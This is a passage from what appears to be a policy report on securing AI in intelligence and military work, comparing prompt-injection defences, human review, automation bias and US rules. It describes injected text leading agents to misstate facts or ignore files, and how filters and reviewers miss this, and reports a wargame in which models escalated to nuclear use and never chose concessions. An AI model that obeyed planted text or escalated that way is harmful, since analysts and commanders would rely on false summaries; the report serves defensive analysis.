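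| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Source labels | Marks outside text as data | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Repeated request | Restates the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Detection and removal | Deletes text that looks like an injection | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Limited tools | Checks each tool request against a policy | 15.4% | 74.9% |
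| Trusted sources only | Tracks where each value came from and accepts important ones only from trusted fields | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Source labels add almost no work for the analyst, but they barely reduced the attacks. They are still worth having because they also let a human reader see which sentences came from the adversary.

Detection did much better on average, but it was weaker against the attacks that matter most to an analyst. With detection, text that gave the agent a new goal worked 2.4% of the time, while text that misstated the current facts still worked 12.1% of the time. A filter can recognize an order more easily than a false statement that looks like ordinary evidence. Zhang and colleagues also examined how two of the models responded without any defence, and these models too flagged manipulation most often when it targeted their goal.

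Limiting the tools did little here because the attacker used tools that the task required. The agent had to issue a refund anyway, and only the amount was wrong. The benchmark probably understates what this defence can do, since an assistant with no delete tool can't delete the captured files whatever it reads. However, limiting the tools can't ensure that a summary is accurate, and it slows the analyst down because she has to move files and update records herself.

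The strictest defence, CaMeL, stopped nearly every attack, but the agents then completed fewer than one in seven normal tasks. Zhang and colleagues wrote its policies themselves, and policies better suited to the work might let the agents complete more of it. In each of the 90 cases, the user named a record or procedure that settled the disputed question. An intelligence agency analysing a captured archive would have no such record, so a model that accepted important facts only from trusted fields would have very little to report.

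An agency could instead separate the reading from the analysis. One model, with no tools and no other documents, would read each captured file alone and fill in a short form with the date, the cargo and the company. Ordinary software would check that each entry was the right type, and a second model would compare the forms with the agency's own reports. The planted invoice could still make its own form false, but it couldn't suppress other files or, provided the form had no room for free text, pass instructions to the second model. The analyst would lose everything the form had no field for, such as a nickname that appears in two letters or a sudden change of tone, and those details are often what she is looking for.

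Human checks work well when the analyst can compare a claim with the passage it came from, but poorly against omissions, which leave her no passage to check. Dziemian and colleagues add that an agent's logs are usually too long for a person to inspect properly. If the planted invoice has made the assistant ignore ten files, analysts could read a random 5% of the archive, or 2,000 files, themselves. At five minutes a file, this would take one person about 21 working days, and the sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. Asking a second model from another developer would be much faster, but Dziemian and colleagues found attacks that worked across several families of models.

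Willison (2026) accepts that training has made injection much harder, but he still advises against using a model where an injection could cause irreversible damage. He noted that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed where 6,000 attempts in one test had failed. By that standard, an agent shouldn't be able to delete captured files or change a watch list unless a person approves each change or the agency keeps a copy it can restore. An analyst can also correct a false summary if she still has the original files, nobody has acted on the summary yet, and something gives her a reason to look again.

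## When a model's output informs a national-security decision

A false summary does harm when somebody relies on it, and in an intelligence agency several people usually handle it first. Suppose an AI assistant summarizes a week of reports about an airbase across a hostile border. An analyst uses the summary to write that an attack in the next month is unlikely. A briefer reduces her page to one sentence, and a commander then decides to keep two squadrons at home.

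| Step | How an error gets in | Who could catch it | What that person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The assistant leaves out a report of fuel trucks arriving | The analyst | A list of the reports it didn't use, and time to read some |
| Assessment | The analyst treats five reports from one informant as five sources | A colleague who reviews the draft | The original reports and where each came from |
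| Briefing | "Unlikely, on thin evidence" becomes "unlikely" | The analyst | A look at the final wording |
| Decision | The commander takes "unlikely" to mean "won't happen" | The commander's staff | Enough standing to object |
| Afterwards | Nobody compares the assessment with events | Whoever keeps the record | The saved summary, its sources and the model's version |

The analyst has the best chance of catching a mistake in the assistant's summary, because she is probably the last person who will open the original reports. A colleague who checks her draft against the summary will find that they agree, and will approve the mistake. If two reviewers work independently and each misses a tenth of all errors, only 1% get past both. But reviewers who read the same faulty summary will tend to miss the same errors, so the second adds very little.

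In November 1979, a training scenario on a US warning computer looked like a large Soviet missile attack. Officers found the mistake within minutes because they could check the satellites and radars directly, which showed no attack. They needed that separate source because a second person reading the same screen would have seen the same false attack.

### The same mistake in a business and in a war

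When our pump maker's assistant gives a customer the wrong delivery date, the customer complains and gets an apology. Financial errors can be much larger, but most of them cost only money.

| | Customer service | Finance | Warning of an attack | Choosing targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A refund or a lost customer | A bad loan or a large trading loss | Unprepared forces, or a needless war | Deaths |
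| Reversibility | Usually easy | Often possible with compensation | Rare once forces have moved | None |
| Time to check | Days | Seconds for a trade, weeks for a mortgage | Hours to weeks | Years for a fixed site, minutes for a vehicle |
| Correction from outside | The customer complains | Borrowers, auditors and regulators object | Few outsiders know the assessment exists | People at the site don't know it is on a list |
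| Who gains from the error | An occasional cheat | Fraudsters | The state planning the attack | An enemy hiding its forces |

National-security and business uses overlap a little. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, less time than many military decisions take. And most of what soldiers ask a chatbot to write, such as a training schedule, matters no more than a delivery date does in business.

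Secrecy has the largest effect on how long an error goes uncorrected. A business hears about its mistakes from thousands of people who know the right answer and have a reason to complain. An agency keeps its assessments from nearly everyone who could correct them, including the people it has misjudged, so it has to pay staff to look for errors that a company's customers would report for free.

### What an accuracy figure hides

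Agencies and businesses both test a model before they rely on it, and often report its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports, of which 100 matter. Its model flags 90 of those 100, along with 495 (5%) of the 9,900 that don't matter. An adversary then keeps the model from flagging ten of the 90, perhaps with planted text.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
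| Important reports flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Important reports missed | 10 | 20 |
| Unimportant reports flagged | 495 | 495 |
| Unimportant reports passed over | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Accuracy | 94.95% | 94.85% |
| Share of important reports found | 90% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are right | 15.4% | 13.9% |

The number of important reports that nobody sees has doubled, but accuracy has fallen by only 0.1 percentage points. Nobody would notice that drop, because chance variation in the false flags alone would typically move accuracy by about 0.2 points from one batch to the next. A program that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate, better than either version, because 9,900 of the 10,000 reports don't matter.

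Recall, the share of important reports that the system finds, is a much better measure, but calculating it requires knowing which reports were important. An agency could read a random sample of 500 reports that the system passed over, but it would expect to find an average of about 0.5 important reports before the attack and about one after it, a difference too small to notice.

Recall is also an average, so it can conceal a failure on one subject. Suppose 12 of the 100 important reports concern one port, and the system had flagged 11 of them. If all ten hidden reports are about that port, the system now flags only one of the 12. An agency could catch this by planting test reports on each subject it cares about and checking that the system flags them. Banks do something similar, since a fraudster also chooses which transactions to disguise. The pump maker's errors are mostly scattered, so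 it can usually rely on an average.

### The analytic standards, and what a model would have to supply

US intelligence analysts work under formal standards meant to let others check their reasoning. The standards are set out in *ICD 203*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Congress had asked for analysis that is timely, objective, free of political considerations, based on all available sources and properly reasoned. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the government site intel.gov, the standards date from 2007, and the director approved them again in January 2015 and June 2023. Three of the requirements on reasoning are hard for a language model to meet.

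An intelligence analyst must describe the quality and credibility of her sources, such as whether an informant saw something himself or heard about it from someone else. To meet the same standard, a model would have to supply, for each sentence it writes, the passage that supports it, the origin of that passage, and a warning if two passages trace back to the same person. Retrieval software can attach a report number automatically, but someone still has to check that the report supports the sentence, because models sometimes cite a real document for something it doesn't contain.

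She must also express uncertainty consistently. The directive ties words to ranges, so "likely" means a probability of roughly 55% to 80%, and it separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in her judgement. A model may write "likely" only because the word is common in sentences of that kind. An agency can test this by asking the model about several hundred past events and counting how many of the ones it called "likely" actually happened. The events must be more recent than the model's training data, which might otherwise contain the answers. Invasions matter most but are too rare for such a test, and a model that does well on ordinary questions may still be unreliable about them.

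Finally, she must consider alternatives. Aircraft gathering at the base could mean an attack, an exercise or a bluff. A model can list ten explanations in a few seconds, but the list is useful only if it also gives the evidence that would distinguish them, such as field hospitals stocking blood, which they seldom do for an exercise.

The requirement to use all available sources can conflict with need-to-know. If the assistant retrieves only what the analyst may read, it can't warn her that a report in a compartment outside her access contradicts the summary. A senior reviewer with wider access has to check for such reports.

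ODNI also scores finished assessments against the standards. *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound* (2019), a post on timvangelder.com, questions whether the scoring method is reliable or valid and notes that the document describing it doesn't appear to be public. If trained reviewers can't agree on whether a human analyst has met a standard, a good score for a model would be weak evidence that the model has met it.

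### Automation bias

All these checks depend on people disagreeing with a model when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Some people have the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because a machine gave it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't choose a theory to fit the results. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

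People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to follow it too readily, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. This is a little worrying for a military that has just given chatbots to three million people, because a short introductory course could move staff from suspicion to overconfidence.

The participants were members of the public, and soldiers may behave differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public and found that the military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. The paper presents this as the first direct experimental evidence from a military population.

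The result is encouraging, but a survey scenario leaves out tired officers, a queue of further cases and a commander waiting for an answer. The paper warns that harm may come from decisions high up in a military organization rather than from one operator's bias. If a headquarters gives each reviewer a minute per case, even a sceptical reviewer will approve most of them.

### Three models in a simulated nuclear crisis

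People may also ask a model what to do, and its advice could be biased in one direction. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from 30 options, described in words without numbers, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate the confusion of war, the game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, with a 5% to 15% chance for nuclear actions.

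| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games reaching the level of strategic nuclear threats | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes both deliberate and accidental all-out wars. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, and reached it twice only because the accident rule escalated actions that were already extreme. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and aimed at military forces. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options, even when it was losing badly.

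GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. Without a deadline, it seldom used nuclear weapons and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another, so testers should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario.

The game is much weaker evidence of what a government would do. Its rules gave territory to whichever side took the more extreme action, so escalating was often good play. The models faced no voters and no real casualties. No people played the same game for comparison, though Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China scenario. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that he can't fully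 separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. All three developers have since released newer models.

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The models are more likely to draft options for an official to choose from, and their omission of concessions could matter in that role. A tired official might not notice that a list of five responses contains no way to back down. Staff could require every list to include one, and could ask the model the same question with and without a deadline to see whether the advice changes.

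### The strike on the school in Minab

The war between the United States and Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest public case of AI in targeting. The US military confirmed that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. The total reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

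Accounts of what the AI did are less firm. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes Claude, inside Palantir's Maven software, as ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications. It also cites a Washington Post report that the software generated hundreds of coordinates on the first day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, also relying on press reports, puts the number of suggestions at roughly 1,000. That is close to the number of targets struck, but nobody has shown publicly that the suggested targets were the ones struck.

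On the first day, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. Later reports put the number of children killed at about 120. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

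Most of the evidence about the cause points to an old record. Sources told CNN that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times found that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool. But the tool was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry.

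Former officers and people familiar with the campaign also told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human error was to blame. They said a fixed site like the base would normally have come from a list people had compiled over decades, whereas the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. These sources are unnamed, and some may want to protect Maven's reputation.

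In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the causes of the strike on an Iranian school, together with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. A partisan newsletter relayed the report under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which goes well beyond what Bloomberg reported. More than 120 House Democrats had asked in March whether Maven identified the school as a target and whether a person verified it. The public still has no official answer to either question.

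There is therefore good evidence that an outdated database entry was a cause, but not that a model picked out the school. The database error could have killed the same children without any AI. The software may still have contributed by turning the entry into a strike too quickly for anyone to question it.

### Whether speed leaves time for judgement

Supporters of AI in targeting can cite the Minab case in their favor. The school had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite images, or just an internet search, could have prevented the strike, and software can run such searches for every entry on a target list. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag doubtful sites for a person to examine. This check would require few resources and seems well worth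 doing, although an enemy could exploit it by registering fake schools at its bases.

Wider coverage doesn't guarantee better recognition. Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, according to Defense Department data reported by Military Times. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told the publication that automatic targeting finds fewer than half the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

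*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that the early use of Maven in Somalia coincided with more civilian harm, and found no evidence that AI had reduced that harm. This is a serious objection to the claim that AI makes strikes more precise, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year it started Maven.

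Human review can become a formality as the number of targets grows. If 20 officers split 1,000 targets and each works for ten hours, they have 12 minutes per target. Reviewers also need current information, because the people who reviewed the Minab site could only confirm what their records already contained. Target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone did it before the Minab strike. O'Connor reports that former officials think the people behind these systems may be unable to keep up.

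A military could test whether its reviewers are exercising judgement by adding known errors to their target lists and recording how many they reject. It could also limit the number of targets to what reviewers can properly check, at least for sites that aren't about to move. The case for speed is much stronger for a missile launcher that will drive off in ten minutes, because waiting may also lead to deaths.

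US doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting guidance without announcing it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The document, which Bloomberg saw, says that a person initiates actions in today's systems, and it describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also has new material on limiting civilian harm and warns of moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That statement is about present practice and doesn't specify how much the human can check.

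### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The latest edition that can be confirmed took effect in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't contain the phrase "human in the loop" or ban autonomous weapons, although many people believe it requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 edition also lacked both the phrase and a ban.

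The directive relies mostly on testing and approval. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks by striking objects such as missiles.

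The directive applies only to weapon systems, so a program that suggests coordinates to an officer probably falls outside it, even if he accepts every suggestion. The Tomahawk he then fires needs no senior review either, because he chose its target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would close this gap. It would also bring much ordinary software under weapons rules, and the Pentagon would have to decide where the chain begins.

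Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The article called for tighter definitions because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. It is uncertain whether the department has since issued a new edition.

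Congress may settle part of the question. A version of this year's defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the department report incidents with autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill also calls for human judgment, but doesn't specify what an officer would have to examine, or for how long, for his approval to count.

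## What public guidance requires of government and commercial deployments

Congress, the president and the Pentagon can order agencies to secure their AI systems. The National Security Agency (NSA) and its foreign partners mostly give advice, even when it is worded like an order. A company such as our pump maker can ignore nearly all of these orders and this advice unless a law or a contract requires it to comply.

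| Document | Who issues it | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Defence authorization act, fiscal 2026 | Congress | The Pentagon, and its contractors once their contracts change |
| NSPM-11 and NSPM-12 | The president | Agencies with national-security work or systems |
| Directives on national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | Agencies that own or operate such systems |
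| Software instruction of September 2026 | The Pentagon's chief information officer | Pentagon offices and their developers |
| FedRAMP | A federal programme | Cloud companies that hold unclassified federal data for agencies |
| AI Risk Management Framework | The standards agency NIST | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule requires it |
| ISO 27001 | International Organization for Standardization | Companies that have promised it to their customers |
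| Top 10 for language models | OWASP, a non-profit group | Nobody |
| Joint guidance on deployment, data and agents | The NSA and allied agencies | Nobody, unless an agency or a contract adopts it |

A buyer can quickly make an advisory standard binding by naming it in a contract. A rule can also bind an agency without giving anyone outside the agency a way to enforce it. Both of President Trump's June memorandums are orders to his own officials, and NSPM-11 states that it creates no right that a person or company could enforce in court.

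### NSPM-11 and the documents it ordered

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. It replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in 2024, and its attached guidance. The new policy has four parts. Under "adoption", agencies must give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". Under "adaptation", they should use commercial or open-source models and build their own only where security or the mission requires it. "Assurance" covers testing and the rule that no supplier may be able to switch off a system the armed forces depend on. "Accountability" bans censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

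Most of the detail was supposed to follow in other documents, with deadlines 90 or 120 days after the signature.

| Due | Document | Did the memorandum call for publication? | Public by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Policy for governing AI in national security systems | It doesn't say | Apparently not |
| 3 September | Classified annex | No | No |
| 3 October | Joint strategy and baseline AI security practices | Yes, after a White House review | Apparently not |
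| 3 October | Standard methods for testing AI | Where appropriate, after the same kind of review | Apparently not |

The officials responsible may still have met their deadlines, because they only had to submit the security practices and test methods for review by October and could have issued the governance policy privately. But a supplier can't design its product to meet practices it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether the practices address problems such as planted text or shared service accounts. Agencies were also meant to rewrite their own policies once the new guidance came out, so any delay in the guidance will delay those policies too.

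In the meantime, a model on the Secret network still needs a security authorization, and the older rules on access, spills and encryption apply to it as they would to a database. But agencies lack a common standard for problems that only AI systems have.

The memorandum required several agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies by 3 October. These could include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises and help with vetting staff. Help with vetting could be valuable if companies accept it, because the draft SL5 standard left open whether a laboratory could vet its people well enough alone. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, subject to funding.

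Another order, which is harder to reconcile with need-to-know, requires the intelligence and defence agencies to start exchanging data and models across multiple enclaves, or separately protected networks. Sharing a model trained on public text would save money and do little harm, but sharing one trained on compartmented reports could reveal their contents to every office that received it. The order's published text doesn't explain how agencies should tell these cases apart.

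### NSPM-12, the committee and the NSA director

A week later, Trump signed a second memorandum, on the security of national security systems in general. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) mentions AI only in a reference to NSPM-11's plan for computing facilities, but it probably matters as much as NSPM-11 for anyone installing a model on a classified network, because it determines who can give orders about that network.

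The main body is the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which dates from a 1990 directive. NSPM-12 re-establishes it with four members, who represent the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the White House budget office and the NSA. A National Security Council staff member chairs it. Agencies must comply with its directives, and the committee can order an agency to take "any lawful action" with a system in response to a known or suspected threat.

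The NSA director is the "National Manager" for national security systems. He sets encryption requirements, assesses security across the government and tests the products that pass data between networks of different classification. In an emergency he can still order an agency to act, and the order also covers systems that a contractor runs for the agency. But the memorandum moves his standing orders to the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), so permanent rules need the committee's agreement. The CNSS had until about 10 September to decide which orders to keep and put into its own directives, after which he was to rescind the originals.

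National security systems must meet or exceed NIST's security standards unless the CNSS provides otherwise. A bank that voluntarily follows the same standards therefore starts from the same list of controls as an intelligence agency, although the agency then has to add to it.

Encryption is one example of what the CNSS can add. An attacker may record encrypted traffic now and wait for a quantum computer that can break it. Under a CNSS policy, new commercial products for national security systems must support quantum-resistant encryption from 2027, and by 2030 agencies must phase out older products that can't, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urges large organizations to have a plan by 2028 and finish the switch by 2035, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum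 Cryptography* reports. The CNSS deadlines are probably earlier partly because intelligence secrets have to last much longer.

NSPM-12 also orders new thresholds for reporting incidents. The NSA director had 60 days to recommend them, the CNSS had another 60 to adopt them, and agencies then get time to change their procedures, so the process could easily run into December. The CNSS must also review all its existing policies, which would include its 2006 to 2008 rules on classified spills. The memorandum requires a shared portal for the systems' owners and operators but not a public one, so outsiders may not see the results.

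The White House's second June *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the aim is partly to give civilian agencies' national security systems a defence comparable to the military's. That is sensible, since a Top Secret file is no less sensitive on a civilian agency's server. But the memorandum has a broad exception. No measure taken under it may "impede the conduct or support" of military or intelligence activities. Nearly every security control slows some work, so an agency that dislikes a directive could try to cite this wording against it.

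### What Congress required in the defence act

The US defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Its AI security provisions apply to the Pentagon and mostly require it to write its own standards.

Section 1512 gave the department 180 days, until mid-June, to adopt a security policy for AI. The policy must cover AI-specific threats, industry standards, staff training and the whole life cycle of a system, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. A full report was due by 31 August, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). It isn't clear whether the department met either deadline.

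Section 1513 requires a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI the department buys, covering dangers such as insiders, data poisoning and tampering. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the section, adds the theft of systems and data to the list. The department must make the framework binding on companies by changing its contracting rules or taking a similar step. Officials must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Congress asked for a progress update by 16 June.

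Section 1533 is more ambitious, but its deadlines are much later. It requires a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess the department's major systems by January 2028. GenAI.mil could therefore run for about two years before anyone has to finish assessing it under this framework. Its suppliers will probably replace the models several times before then.

Under the section, a system is major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and the section excludes systems used purely for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful and consequential systems may have only a few users. In the hypothetical agency described earlier, an assistant for a compartment with 40 members would fall well below the threshold, even if it held the names of human sources. Other security rules would still apply, but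 Congress hasn't clearly required this assessment for such an assistant.

The act also bans certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek, and requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons. A new steering committee must report by 31 January 2027 on how the Pentagon should adopt and control far more advanced AI. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and by the end of June no public information showed whether it had been set up.

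The Pentagon's software instruction is narrower but has been in force since 8 September. Developers may enter non-public information into generative AI only if the service is approved and runs on the department's own systems, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. For proprietary software, the supplier must guarantee by contract that it won't use prompts to train outside models, and must allow audits. Teams must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety.

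A personal Claude Code account like the one in WIRED's report about the Accenture contractor would seem to break this rule, although it isn't clear whether the agent was still running in September. The rule alone wouldn't have stopped the agent, but it would have made the contractor's mistake easier to identify as a breach.

### Advice from the NSA and its allies

*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA wrote with other American and allied agencies in April 2024, is a good starting point for anyone installing a model. It is meant for organizations that run a model somebody else built, on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the threat is high. It fits a model on a classified network well, but not the pump maker, which rents a service that the vendor runs.

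The guidance advises buyers to ask the developer for a threat model. They should check the model file's digital signature, test the system before use and after every change, restrict access to the weights, and log inputs and outputs. They should keep an earlier version ready in case the current one has problems.

Guidance on data followed in 2025, which ExecutiveGov summarizes as recommending that organizations record where data came from, use digital signatures and keep the data on trusted infrastructure. The guidance warns that an attacker can buy an expired web address that a published data set still points to, then change what people download from it. It also says an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input, which is close to the labelling rule for mixed documents. An agency can follow this advice for its own archive, but it can't do much about the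 billions of web pages its supplier has already used for training.

Government assessors check systems against NIST's large catalogue of security controls, most of which NIST wrote for ordinary software. *SAFE-AI*, published in 2025 by the research organization MITRE, identifies the controls that AI affects and links them to known attacks on four parts of a system: its surroundings, the AI platform, the model and the data. For example, an existing control might require software to check its input. That is easy for a field that accepts only dates but very hard for a captured letter, so an assessor who simply ticks the control off could miss prompt injection.

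SAFE-AI is voluntary, but it could be very useful because agencies must follow the NIST controls it draws on. An assessor can ask a supplier about prompt injection under a control the supplier already has to meet.

In 2026 the allied agencies extended their guidance to AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends deploying agents gradually and limiting them to low-risk tasks. It groups the risks under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. The directorate wrote it with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to NCSC-NZ's *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*. In July the directorate published advice on using agents for cyber defence, which recommends giving them more autonomy only as confidence in the safeguards grows, according to GovTech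 Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

The NSA (2026) announced the agent guidance on 30 April, five weeks before Trump ordered agencies to speed up their use of AI. An official could follow both by giving agents simple, low-risk jobs first, but intelligence agencies would most like to use agents for sorting captured archives and watching networks for intruders, which are not low-risk tasks. Only Trump's memorandum binds the agencies, so an official who has to choose between it and the guidance will probably choose speed. October's joint practices on agent incidents are also voluntary.

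Britain has a similar split between voluntary and mandatory guidance. In January 2025, the government published a voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security, with 13 principles for developers and the organizations that use their systems. The Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI is mandatory within the ministry.

### What a company follows

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A firm following it decides who is responsible for AI, works out where it uses AI and who could be hurt, tests for those harms, and then deals with the worst ones. NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework covers the network around the model, including how to detect an attack and recover from it. Neither framework sets minimum requirements, so the pump maker could follow both carefully and still give its assistant an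 all-access account.

FedRAMP is much more specific. A cloud company that wants to hold unclassified federal data must meet a set of NIST controls and have them independently assessed. The pump maker doesn't need the approval, but it can benefit by choosing a cloud service that an assessor has already examined. As with an impact level, it should check that the approval covers the particular AI product it is buying.

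ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security. An auditor certifies that a company has a working process for finding and handling its security risks. The company chooses which part of its business the certificate covers, and it can leave out controls the standard lists if it explains why. A certificate is therefore decent evidence that the company manages security in an orderly way, but it doesn't do much to show that a particular chatbot resists attack.

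OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language models is the most directly useful to an engineer. The 2025 edition begins with prompt injection and also covers leaked information, supply-chain weaknesses, poisoned data, exposed system prompts and agents with too much power. Intelligence agencies face largely the same technical problems. The list doesn't cover risks that depend on government classification, such as an answer that becomes classified because it combines three harmless facts about a ship.

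A firm can also fall under both sets of rules. The pump maker's submarine drawing is probably controlled unclassified information (CUI), and defence contracts normally require a firm that stores such a drawing to follow NIST's security requirements for CUI. For many contracts, the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification requires an outside assessor to confirm that the firm follows them. If the firm uses its assistant to search the drawing in a commercial cloud, that service generally needs protection equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate level. The firm could put the drawing on a separate approved system and leave its other files where they are, which would usually be cheaper than raising the whole company to the same standard.

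### The controls side by side

The table compares the usual requirements. The third column covers unclassified government work, though some of the rules in it apply only to the Pentagon or its contractors. The last column lists the additional requirements for classified work.

| Control | Shared with business | Stricter in government | Only for classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Two-step sign-in, and a separate short-lived credential for each agent | Government identity cards, and approved AI services for non-public information | A clearance and need-to-know, plus individual admission to any compartment |
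| Network separation | Dividing the network so that an intruder can't move freely | Controlled access points for CUI, such as those on NIPRNet | Isolated networks, with approved devices or procedures for any transfer between them |
| Logging | Records of sign-ins, prompts and an agent's actions | Records of the models, versions and main data sets used to write or test software | Classified logs, which only cleared people with a reason may read |
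| Personnel vetting | References, and criminal-record checks where the law allows | Background checks for people with access to federal systems | Investigations of debts, foreign ties and past conduct, followed by continuous checks |
| Supplier checks | Security certificates, contract terms and signed model files | FedRAMP or impact-level approval, bans on some foreign products, and audit rights | Equipment dedicated to government, with cleared support staff |
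| Testing | Attacks by the firm's own testers before launch and after changes | Independent assessment against NIST's controls | Tests with classified data or attack methods, whose results may stay secret |
| Incident reporting | A response plan, and notices that privacy law or contracts require | Fixed reporting duties, such as 72 hours for certain defence contractors' incidents | The spill procedure, with a damage assessment if intelligence work is affected |

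The second column lists most of the measures that stop ordinary attacks, and any competent firm could carry out all of them. The breach of the FBI's jobs website suggests that a careful bank may well do so better than a neglected government office.

In the third column, someone outside the project usually checks the work and can refuse permission. Unlike the pump maker's managers, an agency official needs authority to accept a weakness and must sign the decision.

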